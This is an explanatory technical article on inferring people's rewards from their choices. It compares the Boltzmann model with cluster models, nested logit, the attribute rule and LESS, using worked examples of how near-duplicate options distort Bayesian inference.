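# Inferring what people want from their choices: the Boltzmann model and cluster models compared

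## What does a machine assume when it treats a choice as evidence of what someone wants?

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose. Programs that act for people need some account of those people's goals, but writing the goals down by hand tends to go wrong. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from that difficulty and treats people's behaviour as a source of information about what they want, alongside the goal a designer specifies. For example, a person steers a robot arm, picks the better of two answers or switches a machine off, and a program infers the person's goal from that act. When the acts are demonstrations of a task, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

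To infer what someone wants from their choices, a machine needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which treats every available option as a separate alternative. Others include cluster models, which treat a group of similar options as one.

### Rewards, features and Bayes' rule

A reward function, R, gives each option a number for how much the person wants it. No program can learn a separate number for every option it may encounter, so R usually depends on a feature vector, a list of the option's measured properties. Economists build their models of consumer choice the same way. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, traces this approach to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are the parameters, θ, that the machine has to learn.

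Take a person crossing a room with a rug in the middle. The short route has four steps, two of them on the rug. The long route goes round the rug in six. These two routes are the choice set, the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, and the features are the number of steps and the number of steps on the rug. Suppose an observer has two hypotheses about θ:

- The person protects the rug. Each step costs 0.5 and each step on the rug costs a further 1.5, so the short route has reward −5 and the long one −3.
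- The person does not care about the rug. Each step costs 0.5 and that is all, so the short route has reward −2 and the long one −3.

The person takes the long route. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice | θ)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the choice. The second is the likelihood, the probability that a person with parameters θ would make the observed choice. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities of all hypotheses sum to one, is the posterior. If the observer sees several choices, and each depends only on θ, their likelihoods multiply. Two hypotheses are easier to compare using odds. The observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods, called the Bayes factor.

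Nothing so far says where the likelihood comes from. That is the job of the model of the person.

### The Boltzmann model

Under the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, a person facing the choice set C picks option c with probability

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, turns the exponentiated rewards into probabilities. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks better options. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

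With β = 1, a person who protects the rug takes the long route with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88. A person who does not care takes it with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−2)), or 0.27. The Bayes factor is about 3.3. An observer who began at even odds now believes with 77% confidence that the person protects the rug; one who began at 20% has moved to 45%. The same choice counts for less or for more as β changes:

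| β | P(long route), protects the rug | P(long route), does not care | Bayes factor | Posterior from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 | 21 | 95% |
| infinity | 1 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

An observer who assumes the wrong β infers too much or too little from every choice. But doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability in the model unchanged. Choices therefore identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*), and a claim about the "right" β has no meaning until someone fixes that scale.

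The bottom row of the table is a simpler kind of inference. Divide the probability of a rejected option c by that of the chosen option c*, and the result is exp(β(R(c) − R(c*))). As β grows, this ratio goes to zero if the rejected option has the lower reward and to infinity if it has the higher one. In the limit a hypothesis survives only if

R(c*) ≥ R(c) for every c in C.

The choice now gives a set of inequalities that the reward function must satisfy. The example has only one, which requires the extra penalty for a step on the rug to be at least the penalty for an ordinary step. When rewards are weighted sums of features, Jeon and colleagues describe such a comparison as a flat plane that cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the learner discards one half.

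The inequalities are easy to handle, but they have two weaknesses. A reward function that gives every option the same number satisfies all of them, so the learner cannot conclude from them that the person cares about anything. And if the person takes a worse option by mistake even once, the learner permanently rules out the true reward function. The Boltzmann model gives every option some probability at any finite β, so a mistake only lowers the learner's credence in the true reward function, and later choices can raise it again.

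### Why this formula

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call the Boltzmann model the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment, and Pitis calls it the default in reinforcement learning two years later. Researchers use it partly because it is convenient, since the formula is smooth and has one free parameter. Another reason is that it can be derived from at least three quite different starting points.

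The oldest goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom about choice. Its best-known consequence is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is available. If a person picks coffee twice as often as tea when only those two are on offer, the ratio stays at two to one when milk joins them. The Boltzmann model implies IIA in two lines. Write Z for the normaliser:

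P(a | θ, C) / P(b | θ, C) = [exp(β R(a)) / Z] / [exp(β R(b)) / Z]

= exp(β(R(a) − R(b)))

Z cancels, and no other option appears in what is left. (Readers may meet the opposite claim. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the model violates IIA, which the two lines above show to be a mistake. It is people who may violate it.)

Deriving the Boltzmann formula from Luce's axiom requires a further assumption. The axiom gives each option some positive desirability v and makes its probability v divided by the sum of all the v's. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that this becomes the Boltzmann formula only if desirability is also assumed to be the exponential of reward. Pitis replaces that assumption with a stronger version of IIA, in which the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference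 between their rewards. If ψ(x) is the ratio for a difference of x, then ψ(x) × ψ(y) = ψ(x + y) for any two differences x and y, because the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c has to equal the ratio of a to c. If better options are also more probable, the only functions that satisfy this are exponentials, ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β above zero. The argument needs three options because it relates the ratios of three different pairs. Pitis offers it as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce meant to describe how people choose.

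A second derivation assumes that a person always picks the option with the highest utility, where each option's utility is its reward plus a random disturbance. Each disturbance is a separate draw from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians also use for the largest of many random quantities). Bierlaire gives the steps in *Derivation of the logit model*. The highest utility among the rivals of an option c is also a Gumbel variable, centred on (1/β) ln Σ exp(β R(c′)), with the sum over the rivals. The person picks c when its utility exceeds this maximum. The difference between two such variables follows the logistic distribution, so the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that the person picks c. A larger β means smaller disturbances, and at β = 1 their standard deviation is about 1.28 units of reward.

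The noise is assumed to be Gumbel, rather than the more usual normal, because no other distribution reproduces Luce's axiom for choices among three options, provided the disturbances are independent and identically distributed. Yellott (1977) proved this in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. For choices between two options, other distributions also reproduce the axiom. Yellott also found a weaker condition that singles out the Gumbel. Suppose someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each. If the chance of choosing coffee stays the same whatever k is, the noise must be Gumbel. This condition covers only the case in which every drink has the same number of servings.

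Jeon and colleagues add a third derivation in the appendix of their paper. It begins with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough. Suppose the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy tells the observer to pick the one that is as spread out as the constraint allows, so as to add no further information. To find it, maximise

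−Σ p(c) ln p(c) + β (Σ p(c) R(c) − (max R − ε))

over distributions that sum to one. Setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives ln p(c) = β R(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann model again, and β turns out to be the multiplier that enforces the shortfall. Each ε goes with one β. A person who protects the rug and has β = 1 falls short by 0.24 on average. A shortfall near zero corresponds to β near infinity, the shortfall of a random chooser to β = 0, and a still larger one to a negative β, a person who tends to pick what is worse.

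Pitis takes the agreement of so many derivations as evidence that the form is important. This agreement is weaker evidence about people than it seems. Luce's axiom and the Gumbel noise do not provide independent support, since Yellott showed that each implies the other when there are at least three options and the noise is independent. The maximum-entropy argument describes what an observer who knows only the average shortfall should believe. It also takes the list of options as given, and listing them differently yields a different distribution. None of the three derivations is based on observing people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on this ground, arguing that people depart from the best option in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a question sways them, and that random noise around the best option does not capture this.

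### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula applies to more than people picking items off a menu. On their account, a great deal of behaviour is a "reward-rational" choice, meaning an approximately rational choice from a set of options that the person may never have seen listed. To use a new kind of behaviour, a designer specifies the choice set and a grounding function, which translates each option into something that has a reward, usually a trajectory (the whole course of a robot's movement).

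A comparison is the plain case. The person sees two trajectories and picks one, so the choice set has two members and the grounding does nothing. The Boltzmann model then becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))),

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952 on ranking by paired comparisons. It is the standard model of preference in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. With only two options IIA holds trivially, and a single pair can hardly tell this curve from its competitors. Yellott notes that Luce himself had tabulated the predictions for pairs and found them virtually identical to those of a model with normal noise.

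In a demonstration, the person performs the task once, without being shown any alternatives. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every trajectory the person could have performed. Under this assumption, a demonstration can be very informative because the person has preferred one trajectory to all the others. In their simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning.

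Learning from a physical correction requires both a set of options and a grounding function. When a person pushes a robot arm as it moves along its path, the options are all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. A push has no reward of its own, so the grounding function maps it to a trajectory, which does. It smoothly bends the robot's planned trajectory through the point to which the person pushed the arm, keeping the two ends fixed. The learner infers that the person preferred this trajectory to those that other pushes would have produced. The off switch can be treated the same way. The options are pressing it and leaving it alone, which correspond to the robot freezing where it is and the robot carrying on.

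### What the normaliser carries

In all these cases, someone other than the person choosing wrote down the choice set. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because the learner does not observe it and may get it wrong. Such an error distorts the inference through the normaliser.

It may seem odd that the normaliser should matter, since it cancelled in the proof of IIA. But that proof compares two options under one reward function. Inference compares one option, the chosen one, under two reward functions, and each of them has its own normaliser:

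Bayes factor = exp(β(R₁(c*) − R₂(c*))) × Z₂ / Z₁

In the rug example, the long route has reward −3 under both hypotheses, so the first factor is exactly one. All the evidence, a factor of 3.3, comes from the second factor, through the reward of the route the person did not take.

Suppose the observer's map also shows a third route, through a hallway, with three steps and no rug. Its reward is −1.5 under either hypothesis. The person knows that the hallway door is locked, so they behave as before, but the observer doesn't know this. Including the hallway adds the same large term to both normalisers, which moves their ratio closer to one. The Bayes factor drops from 3.3 to 1.5, and the posterior from 77% to 59%.

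For a robot arm, the choice set is a continuum of trajectories, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. As is common, Bobu and colleagues use a finite sample of trajectories instead, and they caution that the sampling method can change the inference significantly. The sum also counts near-duplicates as separate options, so a path a hand's breadth from another adds a full term of its own.

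## What changes when some options are near copies of others?

A person can reach a goal by going left or right round an obstacle, and the two routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first and with the same reward, the model gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. The predicted chance of going left halves, even though neither that route's reward nor the person's preferences have changed.

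Bobu and colleagues open their paper with this example. They admit that it looks artificial but argue that it represents real robots quite well. A robot arm can follow a continuous range of trajectories, but that range has limits, so some trajectories have many close neighbours and others have few. A path that runs near the limit of a joint's range, or between two obstacles, has few close neighbours, like the lone route on the left.

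### The duplicates problem

Economists call this the duplicates problem, and they found it long before roboticists did. Gérard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example in which the options were a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony and the same symphony under another conductor. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits Debreu with the point that Luce's model gives two similar options too high a combined probability, and illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. In the best-known version, which Bierlaire gives in *Nested logit*, commuters divide evenly between car and bus. If the city paints some buses red and the rest blue, and the modeller lists the colours as separate options, the predicted share of public transport rises from a half to two thirds.

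Changing the rewards does not fix the prediction, and McFadden explains why. Suppose people are indifferent between any two of the options, choosing each half the time, but when offered all three they take the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. No model that uses only one number per option can produce this pattern. People choose the pony more often than the first bicycle when all three are offered, so the pony must have the higher number. The second bicycle should then lose to the pony more often than to the first bicycle, but it loses to each half the time. To fit these choices, a model also needs some measure of which options resemble each other.

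The derivation from random disturbances shows where the Boltzmann model goes wrong. A disturbance stands for everything the modeller left out of the reward, and Bierlaire lists fares, comfort, convenience and service frequency. A red bus and a blue bus share nearly all of these, but the Boltzmann model gives each bus an independent disturbance. The better of two draws tends to be higher than a single draw, so the model makes bus travel look more attractive when the buses come in two colours.

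McFadden explains the pony example by differences between people. Some prefer animals and others prefer machines, so adding a second bicycle leads hardly anyone to switch from the pony to a bicycle. This can happen even if each person follows the Boltzmann model exactly. Suppose β is 1, half the people give the pony a reward 5 units above that of each bicycle, and the other half give it a reward 5 units below. The pony's share is 50% against one bicycle and 49.5% against two. A stable share in a population therefore doesn't prove that any individual groups the bicycles together.

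### One formula for both models

The cluster model builds the grouping into the individual. Sort the options into clusters, so that all members of cluster c have the same feature vector and hence the same reward R(c), and let n_c be the number of members. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that the person picks something from c is the sum over its members:

P(cluster c) = n_c exp(β R(c)) / Σ n_k exp(β R(k)), with the sum over all clusters k.

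Under the cluster model, the person first picks a cluster by its reward and then picks a member at random:

P(cluster c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(k)).

Both are cases of one formula,

P(cluster c) = w_c exp(β R(c)) / Σ w_k exp(β R(k)),

in which the cluster weight w_c is n_c for the Boltzmann model and 1 for the cluster model. Within a cluster the two models agree, since each member gets P(cluster c) / n_c. In the two-route example, the right-hand cluster has weight 3 or weight 1, and the probability of going left is accordingly 0.25 or 0.5. Which is closer to what people do is an empirical matter, and Bobu and colleagues ran a small online study to find out.

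The formula doesn't specify what counts as a feature, and this choice affects the model's predictions. Suppose the person cares only about the length of the route and avoiding the obstacle, and the designer lists only those two features. All four routes then have the same feature vector and form a single cluster, from which the person picks at random, so the probability of going left is 0.25 again. To get 0.5, the designer must add a feature for the side of the obstacle, even though it has no effect on the reward. Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with features of this kind. They also recognise the opposite danger, that a feature which differs for every option puts each one in its own cluster and brings back the Boltzmann model. The designer therefore needs a list of the differences people notice, which can't be derived from their reward function.

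### Nested logit

Nested logit, a model from econometrics, contains both of these as extreme cases. The modeller sorts the options into groups called nests. An option's utility is its reward plus two disturbances, one shared by the whole nest and one specific to that option. Bierlaire derives the choice probabilities in three steps, which are simple when all options in a nest have the same reward.

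1. Within a nest, the shared disturbance cancels. What remains is an ordinary Boltzmann choice with its own rationality coefficient, β_in.
2. The value of a nest is the expected utility of its best member. Apart from a constant, this is (1/β_in) ln Σ exp(β_in R(i)), with the sum over the members i. With n_c members of equal reward, it comes to R(c) + (1/β_in) ln n_c.
3. The choice between nests is a Boltzmann choice over these values, with coefficient β. The exponential of β times the value is n_c^(β/β_in) × exp(β R(c)).

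Write μ for the ratio β/β_in, which lies between 0 and 1. The cluster weight is then

w_c = n_c^μ.

At μ = 1 this is the Boltzmann model, and as μ goes to 0 it becomes the cluster model. At μ = 0.5, the three right-hand routes have a combined weight of 1.73, and the probability of going left is 0.37. The utilities of two options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − μ². As μ goes to 0, this correlation goes to 1, so two copies have the same random disturbance and the second copy adds no new draw.

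A practical advantage of the model is that μ can be estimated from data. Bierlaire fits it to 2,544 observations of choices between airline itineraries, putting one-stop flights with one airline and one-stop flights with several airlines in a nest and leaving the non-stop flight outside. The estimate of μ is 0.55, and a likelihood-ratio test clearly rejects the plain logit. At that value, two equally good copies would count for about one and a half options. But the two kinds of one-stop flight are hardly copies of each other, so this is evidence that intermediate weights occur and only weak evidence about true duplicates.

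### Options that overlap

Nests and clusters do not overlap, but many options are alike in one respect and different in another. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give the example of three airlines and two destinations. Airline r flies to both, s only to the first and t only to the second. The traveller likes the two destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. It is reasonable to expect the traveller to choose r three quarters of the time over s alone, three quarters of the time over t alone, and half the time when all three are available. Luce's model cannot produce all three figures, because the first two make r three times as desirable as each rival, which implies a probability of 3/5 when all three are available.

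Their solution, the attribute rule, treats an option as a bundle of attributes. Each attribute x has a value v(x), and each option s has an intensity η(x, s), usually 0 or 1, which records how far it has the attribute. The probability of choosing s from a set A is

P(s) = Σ [v(x) / Σ v(y)] × [η(x, s) / Σ η(x, t)].

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of s, the first inner sum over every attribute y present in A, and the second over every option t in A. The person picks an attribute with probability proportional to its value, then picks one of the options that have it. Suppose the attributes are destinations, and a traveller choosing between r and s picks each destination half the time. For the first destination, r and s are equally likely, and for the second, the traveller always picks r. The probability of r is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If t is added, r and t are equally likely for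 the second destination, and the probability of r falls to 1/2.

Gul and colleagues consider a train and three buses of different colours, and suppose that any one bus beats the train with probability 0.6. Under the attribute rule, "bus" has value 3 and "train" has value 2, so when all four are on offer, the probability of choosing the train is still 0.4, and each bus has probability 0.2. Luce's model, fitted to the same pairwise choices, gives the train a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18.

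Bobu and colleagues turn the attribute rule into a model of trajectories by treating a whole feature vector as one attribute, with value exp(β R). Each trajectory then has exactly one attribute, so the outer sum has one term and the rule reduces to the cluster model. But this model leaves out the overlap that Gul and colleagues set out to describe. For example, airline r has the feature vector (1, 1) and airline s has (1, 0). Because the vectors differ, the model treats the airlines as unrelated options.

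The two papers also differ on what determines the groups. For Bobu and colleagues, it is the designer's features. Gul and colleagues say that attributes belong to the person choosing and cannot be identified from the objects alone. On their definition, two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of choosing the remaining options. A passenger who cares about colour does not regard a red bus and a blue bus as duplicates, even if the buses are otherwise identical. Gul and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough supply of options, one can recover the attributes and their values from choice frequencies. But their proof needs choice probabilities from many different sets of options, which a robot that has watched one demonstration does not have.

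A second theorem shows that, with finitely many options, attribute rules can approximate any behaviour that comes from maximising a randomly drawn utility function. Mixtures of people who each follow Luce's model can do the same if the number of types is unrestricted. An attribute rule with no restrictions on its attributes can therefore fit nearly anything in that family, which limits how much the rule explains by itself. The cluster model makes sharper predictions because its clusters are fixed in advance.

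Decisions made in stages produce duplicates when several paths lead to the same outcome, even if the outcomes themselves are all different. Suppose someone has four equally good outcomes available. They can choose the first immediately, enter a second stage that offers the second and fourth, or enter a different second stage that offers the second, third and fourth. This makes six paths to the four outcomes. A Boltzmann model over the six paths gives the first outcome a probability of 1/6. The version of the attribute rule that Gul and colleagues develop for such problems gives it 1/4, the same as if all four outcomes had been on a single list. Many robot tasks have this structure, because different sequences of movements end in the same place.

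### Weights as prior beliefs

The cluster weights can also be understood as a starting distribution over the options, from which reward pulls the person away. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs and market feedback* (2021) sets out the form this takes for discrete choices, with the cost measured by how far the final choice probabilities p move from a prior q. The person maximises

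Σ p(o) R(o) − (1/β) Σ p(o) ln(p(o) / q(o))

over distributions that sum to one. The same calculation as in the maximum-entropy derivation, with q carried along, gives

p(o) ∝ q(o) exp(β R(o)).

The formula gives the Boltzmann model if q is the same for every option, and the cluster model if every cluster has the same total q, divided equally among its members. The earlier derivation took the choice of list as given, but here it appears in the formula as q. Any set of weights corresponds to some prior, so this derivation gives no reason to prefer either model.

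There is such a reason in the theory of rational inattention. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider a person who does not know what the options are worth and can find out only at a cost. The best strategy leads to probabilities of the same form, P_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P_j exp(v_j/λ), where v_i is the payoff of option i and 1/λ does the work of β. Here the weights P_i are part of the solution. The optimality condition that Matějka and McKay (2014) give in their supplementary material amounts to choosing the weights, which add up to one, so as to maximise the average of

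λ ln Σ P_j exp(v_j/λ)

over all the payoffs the person considers possible.

In the bus example, the person is certain that the red bus and the blue bus have the same payoff, so their two terms combine into (P_red + P_blue) exp(v_bus/λ). Only the total P_red + P_blue matters, so the problem is the same as it was with one bus. If bus and train looked equally promising beforehand, the buses together get a weight of 1/2 and so does the train, as in the cluster model. This equal split requires the person to know that the buses are copies and to have equal expectations of bus and train. Someone who expected the train to be better would give it more than half the weight. Exact duplicates add nothing in this theory, but equal weight for every cluster is a special case. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) later showed that, with other measures of information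 cost, the same approach can reproduce any model with additive random disturbances, including nested logit, for a given prior.

### When the options form a continuum

We can count the members of a cluster only when the options are separate items. For a continuous space, Bobu and colleagues write the Boltzmann model as a density proportional to exp(β R(ξ)), where ξ is a trajectory. Getting probabilities from a density requires a way of measuring volume in the space, called a base measure. The usual choice is to treat equal intervals of whatever coordinates describe the trajectory as equal volumes.

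The predictions depend on those coordinates, even when the physical options and the rewards stay the same. Suppose a robot has to travel 6 metres at a constant speed between 1 and 2 metres per second, and the person guiding it has no preference between speeds. If the designer describes each trajectory by its speed, the Boltzmann model is uniform over speeds, and the probability of going faster than 1.5 metres per second is 1/2. If the designer describes each trajectory by its duration, the model is uniform over durations between 3 and 6 seconds. Going faster than 1.5 metres per second means arriving in under 4 seconds, which has probability 1/3.

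In general, changing coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that measures how much the change stretches each region. This factor plays the same role as w_c, so a stretched region acts like a cluster with many members. This also happens when an engineer describes a robot arm by its joint angles instead of its gripper position. With a discrete menu, one can at least argue that every item should count once. A continuum has no such list of items, so the Boltzmann model makes no definite prediction until someone chooses a base measure.

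### LESS, step by step

LESS adapts the cluster model to such spaces. The name stands for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. Bobu and colleagues start from the cluster model for a finite set of trajectories, in which a trajectory has probability proportional to exp(β R) divided by the number of trajectories with exactly its features. In a continuum hardly any two trajectories match exactly, so they replace the count with a sum of similarities:

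p(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over the trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and becomes an integral when the space is continuous. The similarity s must be symmetric, never negative, and greatest between a trajectory and itself. In their experiments it is a Gaussian function of the distance d between the two feature vectors:

s = (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. A trajectory in a crowd has a large sum under it and loses probability in proportion. If the trajectories form tight clusters a long way apart, and σ lies between the width of a cluster and the gaps between clusters, each sum is close to a constant times n_c and LESS gives almost the same answer as the cluster model. (Another way to do the job is to weight each option by the region of space nearer to it than to any other, its Voronoi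 cell.)

In the speed example, where the options form a continuum, LESS's summed similarity with a narrow bandwidth approximates the density of trajectories at each point in feature space, and dividing by it cancels the effect of the original coordinates. If speed is the feature, the probability of going faster than 1.5 metres per second is close to 1/2, whether the designer generated the trajectories by speed or by duration, but if duration is the feature, the probability is close to 1/3. The result therefore no longer depends on how the designer parametrises trajectories, but it does depend on how the designer measures features. Even the units matter, because a feature in centimetres adds far more to the distance than the same feature in metres. The designer still has to make a choice, but this is arguably an improvement, since a designer who has thought about features has thought about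 what people notice, and joint angles have no connection to that.

### The bandwidth

With a finite sample in which all feature vectors differ, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model at both extremes of σ, because the similarity sums are the same for every trajectory and cancel. When σ is very small, each trajectory is similar only to itself, and this self-similarity is the same for all trajectories. When σ is very large, every trajectory is equally similar to every other, so the sums are again equal.

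The effect is easy to see in the two-route example. Put the left route at 0 on a single feature and the three right-hand routes at 9, 10 and 11, with equal rewards:

| σ | P(left) under LESS |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

The Boltzmann model gives 0.25 and the cluster model gives 0.5. LESS gives a value close to 0.5 only when σ is larger than the spacing within the group on the right and smaller than the distance to the left.

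Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically. Their rule is to choose the σ that maximises

Σ ln( Σ s(ξ, ξ′) ),

with both sums over the sampled trajectories. They describe this as finding the bandwidth under which the sample is most probable. As printed, the rule does not work. The inner sum includes the similarity of ξ to itself, which is 1/(σ√(2π)) and grows without limit as σ shrinks. Every logarithm grows with it, so the best σ is always zero, and at zero the correction vanishes for any sample with distinct features.

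The usual remedy is to leave each point out of its own sum. A very small σ then makes the sample extremely improbable, because no point has a close enough neighbour, so the maximum falls at a positive σ (unless every point has an exact duplicate). Bobu and colleagues presumably did something similar, because they report clear differences between LESS and the Boltzmann model on a robot arm, where two sampled trajectories will almost never have identical features. A smaller error is that the constant in front of the Gaussian is correct only for a single feature. With d features, it should be raised to the power d. This error cancels out of the choice probabilities but makes the bandwidth rule favour values of σ that are too large.

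Even the repaired rule may not select the bandwidth that separates the clusters. In the four-route example it selects a σ of about 5.75, because the lone route on the left has no neighbour closer than 9 and a narrower bandwidth would give that route too low an estimated probability. At that σ the probability of going left is 0.39, a little more than halfway from the Boltzmann model's value to the cluster model's.

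## When does the Boltzmann model learn too much from a choice, and when too little?

The cluster weights change how probable each choice is. They also change what an observer infers from a choice, which is harder to predict. Bobu and colleagues' rule is that an observer using the Boltzmann model over-learns from a demonstration in a sparse region, where few other options have similar features. The observer's beliefs then move further than they should. The observer under-learns from a demonstration in a dense region, where the chosen option has many near copies.

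They attribute this to the normaliser. When a person chooses a path in a dense region, the reward function that best explains the choice also gives a high reward to the many similar paths nearby. The Boltzmann model adds all of these paths to the normaliser, which lowers the probability of the chosen path under that reward function. In a sparse region there are few such neighbours, so the normaliser stays small.

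Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the rule plausible but not obvious, so he checked it. He assumed that people follow the cluster model, because judging whether an update is too large or too small requires a correct update to compare it with. He also used exact clusters instead of LESS's similarity sums. His analysis supports the rule as a tendency. Further algebra shows that the error depends on which two reward functions are being compared, and that choices in sparse regions can also lead to under-learning or to an update in the wrong direction.

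### An unlikely choice need not be informative

Shah considers and rejects a short argument for the rule. In the earlier example of one route on the left and three on the right, going left has a probability of 0.25 under the Boltzmann model and 0.5 under the cluster model. The argument is that the less likely observation should move beliefs further.

The intuition probably comes from the usual way of writing Bayes' theorem. In the notation used so far, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* is

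P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. With P(E) in the denominator, rarer evidence gives H a larger boost, provided P(E | H) stays the same. But P(E) is an average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to the evidence, H included. If all of these fall in the same proportion, the numerator and the denominator fall together and the posterior doesn't change.

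Suppose the person tosses a coin before setting off, and the observer records both the route and the result. "Left, heads" is half as probable as "left" under every reward function, but the observer learns no more from it about what the person wants. With ten tosses, the full observation is about a thousand times less probable than "left" alone, and the observer still infers the same thing.

Evidence is stronger when its probability differs more between the hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An improbable choice is strong evidence for a reward function only if it is far more improbable under the rival reward functions.

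### The posterior odds

To compare the two models properly, write e(c) for exp(β R(c)), the exponentiated reward of cluster c, and write e₁ and e₂ for its values under two hypotheses θ₁ and θ₂. The person picks one particular option from cluster c. Both models give that option the probability

(1 / n_c) × w_c e(c) / Σ w_k e(k),

with w_k = n_k for the Boltzmann model and w_k = 1 for the cluster model. Dividing the posterior of θ₁ by that of θ₂ gives the odds:

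P(θ₁ | choice) / P(θ₂ | choice) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [e₁(c) / e₂(c)] × [Σ w_k e₂(k) / Σ w_k e₁(k)].

The factor 1/n_c and the w_c in the numerator have cancelled because each is the same under both hypotheses. Since 1/n_c has cancelled, it makes no difference which member of the cluster the person picked. The short argument fails because it relied on the low weight of the chosen cluster, and that weight now appears only inside the two sums, where it enters in the same way as the weights of the clusters the person rejected.

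The prior odds and the ratio e₁(c)/e₂(c) don't involve the weights, so they are the same in both models. Any disagreement between the models comes from the last bracket, the ratio of normalisers.

Suppose the person choosing among the same four routes, in clusters of sizes 1 and 3, now has a preference. Under θ₁ the person prefers the left, with exponentiated rewards of 3 for left and 1 for right. Under θ₂ the person prefers the right, and these values are swapped. At β = 1, the reward for the preferred side is about 1.1 units higher.

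| Choice and model | Probability if the person prefers left | Probability if the person prefers right | Bayes factor for "prefers left" | Posterior for "prefers left", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, cluster model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 75% |
| Left, Boltzmann model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 83% |
| Right, cluster model | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Right, Boltzmann model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5/9 | 36% |

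Bobu and colleagues' rule works here. If the person takes the lone route on the left, the Boltzmann model learns too much: it gives a Bayes factor of 5 for "prefers left", when the correct value is 3. If the person goes right, the model learns too little, because it gives a Bayes factor of only 9/5 for "prefers right", when the correct value is also 3.

The Boltzmann model predicts that half of the people who prefer the left will go right, because there are more routes on that side. Going right is therefore weak evidence that someone prefers the right. The model predicts that people who prefer the right will go left only one time in ten, so going left is strong evidence that someone prefers the left.

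### Shah's geometric form

Shah describes the ratio of normalisers geometrically. List the cluster weights as a vector w, with one entry per cluster, and list the exponentiated rewards under each hypothesis as vectors e₁ and e₂. Each normaliser is then the dot product of two vectors, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

Σ w_k e(k) = |w| |e| cos α.

In the ratio of two normalisers, |w| cancels:

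Σ w_k e₂(k) / Σ w_k e₁(k) = (|e₂| / |e₁|) × (cos α₂ / cos α₁).

The lengths of the reward vectors don't depend on the weights, so the two models share that factor too and can differ only in the ratio of cosines. A cosine near one means the hypothesis gives its high rewards to the clusters with high weight.

In the example, the Boltzmann weights are (1, 3). The cosine between the weights and the rewards is 0.6 for "prefers left", whose rewards are (3, 1), and 1.0 for "prefers right", whose rewards are (1, 3), so the ratio of the cosines is 5/3. Under the cluster model the weights are (1, 1), which make the same angle with both reward vectors, so the ratio is 1. These ratios account for the whole difference between a Bayes factor of 3 and one of 5.

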